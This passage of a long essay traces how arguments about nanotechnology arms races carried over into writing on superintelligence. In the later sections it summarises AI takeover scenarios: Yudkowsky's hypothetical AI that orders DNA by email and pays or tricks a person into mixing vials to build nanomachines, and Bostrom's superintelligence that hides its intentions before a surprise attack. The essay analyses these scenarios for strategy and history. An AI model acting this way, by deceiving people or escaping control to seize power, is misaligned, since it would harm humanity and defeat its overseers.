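The 2026 experiments at CBN Nano Technologies bear directly on the argument between Drexler and Smalley because they take place in a vacuum, without water or enzymes, and mechanical motion alone drives the key step. Freitas and Merkle, two of the nanofactory's longest-standing advocates, are among the co-authors.

At first, Blue and colleagues had the kind of trouble Smalley had predicted. On bare silicon, their tool deposited its pair of carbon atoms in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then made a tool for removing silicon, with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium atom that had held the carbon pair. It removed silicon in all 163 attempts, including 100 at 77 degrees above absolute zero, which is much easier to reach than four degrees.

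To add carbon reliably, Cowie and colleagues kept the original tool but covered the silicon with hydrogen except at the target sites, which raised the success rate to 93 percent. Both teams had done what Drexler recommended in 2003, changing the reacting molecules or their surroundings until they got the reaction they wanted. This is good evidence against Smalley's view that dry, mechanical chemistry could not be precise. However, only a few reactions have been demonstrated so far, and nobody knows how many more will be.

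Cowie and colleagues also built upwards, attaching a second carbon pair to the first to make a four-atom chain. They placed eight carbon atoms in four steps, with success rates between 84 and 97 percent, so the whole sequence would work about 70 percent of the time. If each step succeeded 93 percent of the time, a sequence of a hundred steps would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts.

Drexler's 1992 design for a robot arm has about four million atoms. A machine that placed them one at a time, with an average of one mistake per million, would build a perfect arm only about 2 percent of the time. Designs can tolerate some mistakes, and machines might correct others. Blue and colleagues demonstrated a simple correction by removing a stray silicon atom that one of their operations had left on the surface.

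The process is also extremely slow by factory standards. Phoenix's fabricator would add a million atoms a second. Cowie and colleagues approach the surface in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, take a new image after each step, and move to a fresh tool molecule after every transfer. An assembler would have to reload its tools and work without stopping to take images. Nobody has yet used mechanosynthesis to build a gear or a motor, let alone a machine that copies itself.

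GiveWell calls this the "hard" route. The "soft" route starts with DNA or proteins, which fold into shape in liquid. Drexler, the physicist Richard Jones and the scientific adviser Adam Marblestone thought the soft route was more promising, while the physicist Philip Moriarty preferred the hard one. Drexler imagined a kind of 3D printer that would work in liquid and move in steps of about a nanometre. Heat would shake the printer too much for it to position small molecules accurately, so engineers would have to use it to build stiffer machines. Jones doubted that soft machines could lead to hard ones.

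Researchers have built some of the molecular machines that a soft route might need, but none of these machines can make its own parts. By 2006, researchers had modified a rotating protein motor so that adding zinc stopped it and removing the zinc started it again. In 2010, Nadrian Seeman's group at New York University made a DNA "assembly line" in which a walking molecule collected gold particles from up to three stations. In 2018, a team at the Technical University of Munich made a DNA arm that electric fields could swing.

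AI has made new proteins much easier to design. Some models predict how a protein will fold, and others generate new proteins meant to bind to a chosen molecule. A part for an assembler would also have to move on command, release what it was holding and work alongside thousands of other parts.

### Which forecasts have failed

In the 2003 exchange, Drexler quoted Smalley's earlier remark that a scientist who calls something possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, while one who calls it impossible is probably wrong. Drexler used the second part against Smalley, but the first part applies to most forecasts for molecular manufacturing, which underestimated how long it would take.

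In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made one of the boldest forecasts, predicting that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide effective tools against poverty, pollution and disease.

| Forecast | Window | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997: assemblers may arrive in the first few decades of the century | To about 2030–2040 | Open |
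| Phoenix, 2003: perhaps in as little as ten years | 2013 | Passed without one |
| Phoenix, 2003: "very little doubt" within three decades | 2033 | Open, but looks unlikely |
| Phoenix, 2003: development will "surely" become a priority within a few years | About 2008 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2003: useful molecular assembly by the 2020s | End of 2029 | Open, but very likely to fail |
| Brian Wang, 2006: a nanofactory in five to fifteen years | 2011–2021 | Wrong |
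| Phoenix, 2006: a nanofactory programme will probably start within a few years | About 2010 | No known programme by 2015 |

Gubrud's forecast has held up best, partly because he claimed so little. He wrote only that assemblers "may" arrive and gave no probability, so another decade without one would hardly count against him. Elsewhere in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he made the more useful prediction that, unless a serious threat appeared, scepticism would win and nanotechnology research would depend on quick practical results. Public funding has largely followed that pattern.

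Phoenix's guess that a successful programme might soon cost only $100 million was much too optimistic. Jones later told GiveWell that about $150 million over a decade would significantly expand the field, a far more modest goal than building a nanofactory.

In his essay for Nanotechnology Now, Wang also assumed that human-level AI would come after the nanofactory, because engineers would probably need such advanced tools to reverse-engineer the brain. AI has instead advanced much faster than molecular manufacturing. By 2026 it could do much expert work, and its developers had not needed to copy the brain.

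The National Research Council's committee made a more cautious projection, based on existing chip manufacturing. In 2006, chip factories could make wires 90 nanometres wide. The committee estimated that if the smallest features kept halving in size every five years, factories would work at the scale of atoms in about 40 years, or around 2046. It warned that many unpredictable factors could change the date. A factory that could copy itself would also need more than atomic-scale patterning.

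### Later estimates, and what AI changes

GiveWell's 2015 overview, part of the Open Philanthropy Project, found no scientific consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing was possible. The people GiveWell interviewed generally thought some form was plausible. Drexler and Phoenix said a powerful version might take less than a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to build it. The others expected it to take longer. Ten years have passed, but neither condition has been met, so Drexler and Phoenix's estimate remains untested.

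CRN's plan had relied on a closely guarded crash programme, but Phoenix, one of its founders, later changed his mind about the safest way to proceed. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), he preferred gradual, open work by academics and hobbyists because it was less likely to give one country a sudden military lead. He said that a secret government programme might succeed in as few as ten years. He thought a well-organised open effort had a reasonable chance of making structures about a thousandth of a millimetre across within five years, though it could not produce a nanofactory soon.

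Phoenix estimated that the world was spending only about $1 million a year on the technology, apart from any secret work. He also listed advances he expected before factories could copy themselves rapidly, including nanoscale computers built into the machinery, molecular production lines, and materials that were strong and conductive enough. These advances are useful warning signs, though a government might hide them. Phoenix thought a secret programme could avoid notice by hiring competent but less prominent scientists. GiveWell's interviewees disagreed about how plausible such a programme was, but thought that without one, a careful observer was extremely unlikely to be surprised.

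Security specialists had largely moved on to ordinary nanotechnology. In *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, written for a US defence-funded project, Kosal (2014) concluded that the predicted new class of weapons able to change world politics "remains to be realized". Kosal treated self-replicating assemblers as popular hyperbole from the 1980s and 1990s and concentrated on research that countries were actually doing. Kosal also cited David Jeremiah's 1995 comparison with nuclear weapons, but applied it to nanotechnology in general, although Jeremiah was speaking about molecular manufacturing. Kosal's conclusion is therefore good evidence that coatings, sensors and new materials had not upset the balance of power by 2014, but it provides little evidence about what an assembler would do.

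Few people have estimated how likely the technology is. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports that Ben Snodin, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, guessed that advanced nanotechnology had a 4–5 percent chance of arriving by 2040 and a 20–70 percent chance of being possible at all. He stressed that his estimate was unstable. His definition was somewhat broader than Drexler's nanofactory, so a nanofactory would be less likely.

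Most of Snodin's figure came from the possibility of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He put the chance of advanced nanotechnology arriving by 2040 without help from such AI at 1–2 percent. The remaining 3 percent or so came from multiplying three guesses: a 16 percent chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, and a 40 percent chance that, if both held, the AI would lead to the technology by 2040.

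The first of these guesses now looks low. Changing it to 50 percent and keeping the others the same would raise the AI part of the estimate from about 3 percent to 10 percent. Even if transformative AI were certain, that part would reach only 20 percent. AI progress is therefore a good reason to raise the older estimates several times over, but it does not make a nanofactory likely by 2040 unless the other two guesses were also too low.

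AI could help most with design, which Hall expected to take longer than construction. It could also simulate thousands of possible reactions and suggest which to try. But the National Research Council's main complaint was a lack of experimental evidence, and people or automated laboratories would still have to run the experiments on real surfaces.

### What remains if assemblers are impossible

Molecular manufacturing may prove possible but less capable than Drexler's nanofactory. Moriarty, for example, thought it would work only with a limited range of materials. A factory of that kind might copy itself slowly and need many parts from elsewhere. The security claims depend on different features of the technology, so some would hold even if assemblers proved impossible.

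| Claim | What it requires | If assemblers are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| An hour's delay can lose an arms race | Factories that double in minutes | Fails |
| Sensors throughout the oceans expose every submarine | Vast numbers of tiny machines | Fails in this form |
| One small hidden factory can rearm a country | A compact factory that copies itself | Fails |
| Countries stop needing foreign trade | Almost any product from local materials | Mostly fails |
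| Interceptors and shelters blunt retaliation | Very cheap mass production | Weaker, and slower to achieve |
| Small robots disable command systems | Miniature machines and good computers | Survives |
| Intermingled forces reward a surprise attack | Many weapons close together | Survives |
| Rulers no longer need their people as workers | Machines that replace most labour | Survives |

Gubrud himself allowed for fully automated military production without assemblers. These factories could help build more factories, but they would need mines, power stations and computer chips, and would probably multiply much more slowly than assemblers would. On a small scale, the 3D printer from the RepRap project, which Adrian Bowyer started in 2005, was designed to make all the plastic parts for another printer, but people still had to supply the motors and electronics.

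If a country's automated industry doubled every year, a rival that started a month late would be only about 6 percent behind, so neither government would need to act overnight. A lasting difference in growth rates would matter much more. If two countries started with equal industry, and one doubled its industry every year while the other took two years, the faster country would have 32 times as much after a decade. The slower country might consider attacking before the gap became too wide, but it would have years to negotiate first.

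The danger from forces that share the same space would remain, as would the danger Altmann saw in armed robots that must react within moments. Rivals could create both dangers with conventional factories, although they could not come close to filling an entire ocean with weapons.

Arms control would be easier in this case because a conventional weapons industry needs large buildings and steady deliveries of materials, which satellites and inspectors can watch. Gubrud's proposal to monitor mass production would work better for these factories than for the nanofactories he had in mind.

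## What did writers on superintelligence take over?

Gubrud applied his argument to artificial intelligence as well as to assemblers, and writers on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks) now make many claims that sound like his. At least one of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, borrowed from him openly. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) cites Gubrud's paper and thanks him for comments. Other writers went to the same meetings as the nanotechnology authors or published in the same book. For the newest texts on AI and nuclear deterrence, the only evidence of influence is resemblance, which is weak evidence because anyone who wonders how to find a hidden submarine may think of filling the sea with sensors.

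### Gubrud on artificial intelligence

Near the end of *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud wrote that information technology alone might lead to "essentially the same dilemmas, even if molecular assemblers turn out to be unworkable". He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. He cared only whether they could replace people in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, not whether they were conscious or built like a brain.

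Gubrud thought that people, rather than materials or technology, had set the pace of the Cold War arms race. Even workers who believe the enemy is evil get tired, make mistakes and go home, and some resist being drawn into a futile build-up. A machine would do none of this, and a factory could copy it without the twenty years of schooling a person needs. Once machines had replaced people throughout military production, a government could order a build-up and expect it to start without delay or resistance. Factories that need no people could also build more factories, so Gubrud called such a system "potentially self-replicating".

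He admitted that ordinary factories would copy themselves much more slowly than assemblers, which weakens his claim that the dilemmas would be the same. AI could still produce surprises as quickly as Gubrud described, either in weapons that are mostly software or through new weapon designs that existing factories can make.

Gubrud also discussed the "technological singularity", the writer Vernor Vinge's term for a point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. A superhuman technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself", with each hostile state owning a part of it, frightened him more than the common worry that such machines would escape human control. He thought accelerating progress would widen the differences between countries, much as a black hole tears apart a falling object by pulling harder on its near side. This comparison implies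 that small leads grow, which fits badly with his view that no country would get decisively ahead.

Gubrud's 1997 paper used the now-standard term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), but the field did not get it from there. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls looking for a book title in about 2002 and getting the phrase from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only a few years afterwards. An idea about submarines could likewise have appeared twice independently.

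### Bostrom's debt to Gubrud

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He ranked sudden disasters roughly by how likely they were to cause extinction, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

Most of Bostrom's nanotechnology entry is about terrorists or suicidal regimes releasing destructive replicators, and for this part he relied on Drexler and Freitas. He then turned to states and, citing Gubrud, wrote that molecular manufacturing might produce "both arms race instability and crisis instability" to a higher degree than nuclear weapons had. Like Gubrud, he imagined two roughly balanced rivals who keep arming until a crisis turns into war, and he added that the war might destroy humanity.

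Bostrom's remedy also looks like Gubrud's. Gubrud had criticised unilateral "peace through strength" and called for "an integrated international security system". Bostrom wanted governments to stop seeking security "through unilateral strength" and gradually create "an integrated international security system". He gave no source for that sentence, but his paper cites Gubrud elsewhere, and the wording is so close that coincidence is unlikely.

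Gubrud and Bostrom also both had ties to the Foresight Institute. Gubrud had written his paper for a Foresight conference, and Bostrom presented an early version of his at a Foresight gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. Bostrom announced the longer version on the institute's website, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, and suggested that it might become a Foresight white paper. He also thanked Freitas and Mike Treder for comments. Treder did not co-found CRN until December 2002, so some of the influence may have gone from Bostrom to CRN.

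Bostrom changed Gubrud's argument in a way that matters for policy. Gubrud called an arms race unstable if surging ahead could bring a significant advantage. Bostrom wrote that each side would have "dominant incentives" to build up and to strike first. In game theory, a dominant choice is the best one whatever the other side does. If two governments build only because each fears that the other is building, inspectors who can reassure them may stop the race. Gubrud's plan for mutual monitoring assumes that such reassurance can help. But if building is dominant, each government will build even when it is certain that the other has stopped, and only an outside power or a credible punishment can prevent it.

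Bostrom also left out all of Gubrud's material on shelters, interceptors, sabotage and submarine-hunting sensors. He considered a case in which one laboratory has just built an assembler, others will soon follow, and replicators are much easier to make than defences against them. If some countries refused to regulate the technology, he thought a powerful state or coalition might have to force them to do so, in the extreme case with a pre-emptive strike. He did not consider what would happen if one of those countries had nuclear weapons.

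Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, nearly the opposite of Gubrud's conclusion. Both expected advanced AI to speed up nanotechnology. Gubrud thought this could make the change too fast to control, so the world might do better if assemblers came early and people had time to get used to them. Bostrom thought faster progress would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and an adequate defence. He also expected a superintelligence to give good policy advice, whereas he thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

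Speed would help if a single well-behaved superintelligence directed the work. But if rival states each had their own superintelligence, speed would leave them less time to negotiate, as Gubrud feared.

In Bostrom's paper, nanotechnology leads to a war between equals, while superintelligence may produce one winner. He wrote that a small group controlling the first superintelligence might form a world government, and that a human mind copied onto a computer might improve itself until it far outstripped everyone else and then stop others from following.

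Nanotechnology stayed on Bostrom's list of dangers for years. Bostrom (2009) expected it to lead to weapons that would dwarf thermonuclear bombs, and cited Drexler. His paper *Existential Risk* (2013) still named molecular nanotechnology alongside biotechnology and machine intelligence.

### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, saw the danger of nanotechnology as a reason to build AI quickly. In a mailing-list exchange, Yudkowsky (1999) predicted that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive. He thought researchers at the Foresight Institute, or at Zyvex, a company that hoped to build assemblers, would naively publish what they knew. He named grey goo and "nuclear war provoked by a nanotech threat" as the two most likely disasters.

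The nuclear war resembles Gubrud's scenario in which a government discovers tiny machines in its missile bases and launches its missiles while it still can. Gubrud's paper was already on Foresight's website, but nothing in the exchange suggests that Yudkowsky had read it.

He turned this fear into a programme in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999). He considered AI the best way to create greater-than-human intelligence and nanotechnology the invention most likely to wipe out the human race. "To avoid losing," he wrote, "we need to outrace nanotechnology." He wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before nanotechnological warfare could destroy humanity. His solution to the arms race was therefore a decisive lead, in the form of at least one superhuman mind "with enough power to prevent catastrophe".

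No one had built an assembler by 2010, so that deadline was not a good reason to hurry. Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known opponents of rapid AI development.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which also contains Phoenix and Treder's chapter on nanotechnology. By then he was much more worried about the AI itself. He suggested that the first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement might be able to wipe out humanity if hostile, or to stop any hostile AI from arising if friendly.

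He described how an AI without hands might gain such power by developing molecular nanotechnology. The AI works out how to design proteins that do specific jobs. It emails the matching DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which make the material and post it. Then it pays someone to mix the contents of the vials, or tricks them into doing it. The proteins form a primitive machine that accepts instructions, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker, and builds a better machine, which then builds an even better one. He imagined the deliveries and mixing might take about a week.

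The later stages of the scenario follow Drexler's proposed route from proteins to stiffer machines. Yudkowsky added an AI that could do the design work very quickly. Today's protein-design systems have not led to an assembler, but this does not refute the scenario, because it assumed a far more capable AI.

Yudkowsky agreed with Bostrom that AI should come before nanotechnology. He thought a friendly AI would help people deal with nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would provide enormously powerful computers that made AI easier to build but no easier to make safe. He was also sceptical of plans to develop nanotechnological defences before weapons, because attacking had usually been easier than defending. He pointed out that nations still had no shield against a nuclear explosion and relied on a balance of terror. Here he disagreed with Drexler, who had proposed such shields, and Gubrud,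 who thought interceptors and shelters might eventually undermine that balance.

Yudkowsky's blog post *Total Nano Domination* came closer to the old argument about self-sufficient factories. He wrote that nanotechnology could plausibly automate much of the manufacturing in its own supply chain. Most inventions do not let their owner break away from everyone else, because the owner still needs other people's mines, machines and parts. A group that could supply all of these itself could keep its advances private and grow without trading. Treder had argued in 2005 that self-sufficient nanofactories would take away countries' reasons to keep the peace.

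### Decisive strategic advantage

Shulman (2011), then at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, wrote that because a lead in AI might bring "overwhelming military advantage", an arms race could give states a reason to develop AI when caution would suggest going slowly. The states he describes behave like Gubrud's, except that they compete to develop a technology, while Gubrud's compete mainly to make weapons with one they already have.

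In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the subject to a wide public, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. He argued that whether the first project to develop superintelligence would get one depended on the speed of the "takeoff", the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

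Bostrom noted that in past races for important technologies, the follower was typically a few months to a few years behind. He therefore expected a takeoff of days or weeks to produce one winner and a takeoff of decades to produce several competitors, while one lasting months or years could go either way. For example, if the second project is six months behind and the takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader finishes more than five months before its rival begins. If the takeoff lasts five years, the rival begins only a tenth of the way into the leader's takeoff and can watch and copy the leader.

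Gubrud had compared a rival's delay with the time machines take to double. Bostrom applied the same comparison to research, where delays are much longer than the time a frightened government needs to start its factories.

Bostrom also asked whether a leader would use its advantage. He pointed out that the United States did not use its atomic monopoly to take control of the world after 1945. A human government may be unsure of its strength, divided, unwilling to accept the consequences, or content with what it has. He thought an AI might have none of these inhibitions. Gubrud had relied on one of these inhibitions when he doubted that democratic politicians would attack a large nuclear power without provocation.

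In one scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a superintelligence hides its intentions while it prepares, then strikes everywhere at once with nanofactories that release nerve gas or mosquito-like robots. Bostrom's account of how it could build such machines comes partly from Yudkowsky's story of the mail-order proteins, so Drexler's idea reached the book through a chain of acknowledged sources. The simultaneous surprise attack by tiny machines also resembles Gubrud's work, but the resemblance is the only evidence of a link.

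Deterrence works differently in Bostrom's scenario because an AI with copies in many places has no cities or citizens to protect. A government that discovered the AI's plot might not know where to aim its missiles.

Bostrom kept his 2002 view that superintelligence should arrive before nanotechnology. People who develop nanotechnology first have to survive its dangers and then those of superintelligence, whereas if they first get through the arrival of superintelligence safely, it can help them with nanotechnology. AI has moved far ahead of molecular manufacturing, so the world is getting the order that Bostrom and Yudkowsky preferred, but the benefit they expected depends on making the AI safe.

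Drexler himself joined the same debate. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk in London, he argued that people should revise their picture of how superintelligent AI would emerge, because real AI systems now gave them evidence. The same small circle of people has been involved in both subjects for decades, so some ideas must have passed from one to the other in conversation without being cited.

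### The strategy papers since 2025

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They warned that a state far ahead in AI might develop "superweapons" that upset the military balance. They saw superintelligence as a way to speed up all military research, so their warning did not depend on any particular weapon. The Modern War Institute article *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes their comparison of a state with sole possession of superintelligence to "the Conquistadors" facing the Aztecs.

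Treder made nearly the same comparison in 2006, using Pizarro and the Incas. Leaving out nuclear retaliation weakens both versions. There is no evidence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang took the comparison from him, and the Spanish conquests are an obvious example for anyone writing about small forces with better technology.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang focused mainly on how a leading state's rivals would respond. They argued that these rivals would sabotage its AI projects before it could win, by hacking data centres or even bombing them. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Under MAIM the states that are behind attack the leader, the reverse of the pre-emptive war that Phoenix and Treder described in 2008, in which the first state to develop molecular manufacturing attacks everyone else.

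In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated the probability of each step in their argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI). China would have to expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 percent). If so, China would have to delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack (60 percent). The United States would then have to back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these guesses gives about a 25 percent chance that the standoff will work as described.

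Delaney mentioned in passing that a leader in AI could develop "wonder weapons", but he expected even a superintelligence to struggle against nuclear deterrence. A government can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, so hackers cannot easily reach them. Tiny drones might temporarily jam missile launchers with small explosions, but he thought they would be unlikely to stop every launcher, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation.

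These drones closely resemble Gubrud's insect-sized saboteurs, and are even closer to Altmann's suggestion that an attacker could disarm a submarine by blocking its missile hatches. But Delaney described his sources as the original MAIM paper, several recent critiques and a reply to them, none of which belongs to the nanotechnology literature.

Delaney also asked how a leading state could reassure its rivals. The United States might require its AI models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a new AI without that rule. Like Drexler's two-sided missile shield, this would work only if rivals could check that the system had no hidden exceptions. Delaney thought the United States might be unwilling to accept such strict limits.

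*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, comes closest to Gubrud's discussion of nuclear retaliation. It describes three ways in which a state far ahead in AI might escape it:

- **A disarming first strike:** finding and destroying the other side's weapons, or cutting its leaders off from them, perhaps by "flooding the oceans and space with autonomous sensors".
- **Defence:** stopping the missiles, bombers, torpedoes and smuggled bombs that survive.
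- **Managing escalation:** taking what it wants in small steps, with propaganda and deniable attacks, so that no single step seems worth a nuclear war.

The essay gives reasons to doubt that any of these methods would work on its own. An attacker would have to destroy every submarine at nearly the same moment, and the defender could add decoys. Most interceptors in orbit are over the wrong part of the world at any given time, so stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600. A shield would also take years to build, and a rival could add warheads in the meantime. The essay describes a combination as more plausible, with a first strike destroying most of the weapons and interceptors dealing with the rest.

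Gubrud's assemblers were supposed to solve the problem of quantity. If a hundred missiles launched together from one region needed a hundred times as many interceptors as a single missile, the total would be about 160,000. At a tonne each, they would weigh less than a five-thousandth of the billion-tonne arsenal in the earlier illustration of Gubrud's race. The essay does include a scenario in which the United States and China cover their interiors with self-replicating factories. But without Gubrud's fifteen-minute copying time, a rival might have years to respond before those factories produced a shield.

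The essay therefore concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could use the time to protect its weapons. Russia has many more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay predicts that the leading powers will outgrow Russia until the Russian political system fails, as the Soviet Union's did. The smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm or make dependent.

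A commenter on the essay argues that AI could make a country much less sensitive to retaliation, since it could restore destroyed systems from backups and rebuild. Phoenix made a similar claim about dispersed nanofactories in 2006. The essay's author replies that once machines run the economy, leaders who are safe themselves may find it easier to put their citizens at risk. Drexler gave a similar warning in 1986.

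Some institutions have also studied both technologies. RAND published Nelson and Shipbaugh's report on molecular manufacturing in 1995 and has now issued a long paper on superintelligence. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the paper advises the United States to keep its options open because so much about the next stage is unknown. It recommends that the country secure a "geopolitical advantage", but also that it develop technology for verifying international agreements. The two RAND reports are 31 years apart, so their shared publisher is very weak evidence of influence.

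### Which of Gubrud's ideas recur

| Gubrud's idea | Bostrom, 2002 | Delaney | *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelters for the whole population | No | No | No, but a commenter suggests rebuilding from backups |
| Huge numbers of interceptors | No | No | Yes, mainly to stop weapons that survive a first strike |
| Tiny machines that disable missiles | No | Yes, but doubted | No |
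| Sensors throughout the oceans | No | No | Yes |
| Self-copying factories | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intermingled forces that reward a surprise attack | Names the instability but not the cause | No | No |
| Early authors cited | Gubrud, Drexler, Freitas, Jeremiah | None in his account of his sources | None |

Bostrom borrowed Gubrud's general conclusion but none of his ways to escape retaliation. The two recent texts include several of these methods but cite none of the early authors. A shared problem explains this overlap better than hidden influence does, because there are a limited number of ways to stop nuclear retaliation, and Cold War planners had already considered missile defence, shelters and hunting submarines.

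Gubrud's most original argument was that if opposing machines were spread through the same sea or orbit, whichever side fired first would have an advantage. This argument has nearly disappeared because writers on superintelligence mostly ask whether one side can win.

Writers on superintelligence mainly added propaganda, hacking and slow economic pressure. These depend more on skill than on huge numbers of machines, so they suit a technology that is better at reasoning than at manufacturing.

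### Did a decisive lead replace the confrontation between equals?

Gubrud emphasised unstable peace between equals and thought it unlikely that any nation would gain a "decisive lead". Writers on superintelligence focused on such a lead. One explanation is that AI might create a large lead quickly, whereas nanotechnology would not.

Gubrud's own figures complicate this explanation. With a few years' head start and machines that doubled every fifteen minutes, the first country to build an assembler would reach the limits of its materials and energy long before anyone else had started. In his account, the leader would hold back because nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until nanosystems were "very refined", and because democratic politicians would not dare to attack.

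Writers on AI argued that both restraints, the time refinement takes and accountability to voters, could be weaker. A superintelligence might do years of refinement in months, and the leading power might be an AI or a dictatorship with no voters to answer to.

The explanation also overlooks an older source, Drexler, who had feared since 1986 what the first state with assemblers might do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both knew his work. Jeremiah, whom Bostrom also cited, had spoken of "an irrevocable advantage", and CRN thought a lead of a few months might be decisive. The advantage of being first was central to the nanotechnology literature before and after Gubrud, who was unusual in playing it down. Writers on superintelligence may simply have taken the idea from Drexler.

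Gubrud also considered the lead, since he expected fear of a disarming attack to drive the arms race. In 2011 Shulman made an argument with the same structure, that the possibility of a decisive lead makes rivals race even if nobody ever gets one.

The newer writing still considers rivals of roughly equal power. Bostrom expected several competing powers if the takeoff was slow. Delaney wrote that a country would not win just by crossing some fixed threshold a week before its rival, because the outcome depends on the size of the gap. One reader, commenting on *Singletons Rule OK*, understood Yudkowsky to expect either a single dominant group or a high likelihood of total war. This combines the fears of domination and war, though it is only a reader's paraphrase.

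Recent writers are also less sure that a lead would be enough than Bostrom's 2014 scenarios might suggest. Delaney, Goldstein and Salib in *Lawfare*, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* all express doubt that AI could reliably disarm a major nuclear power. This brings the debate back to something like Gubrud's position, in which rivals cannot safely defeat each other but still fear that one of them soon will.
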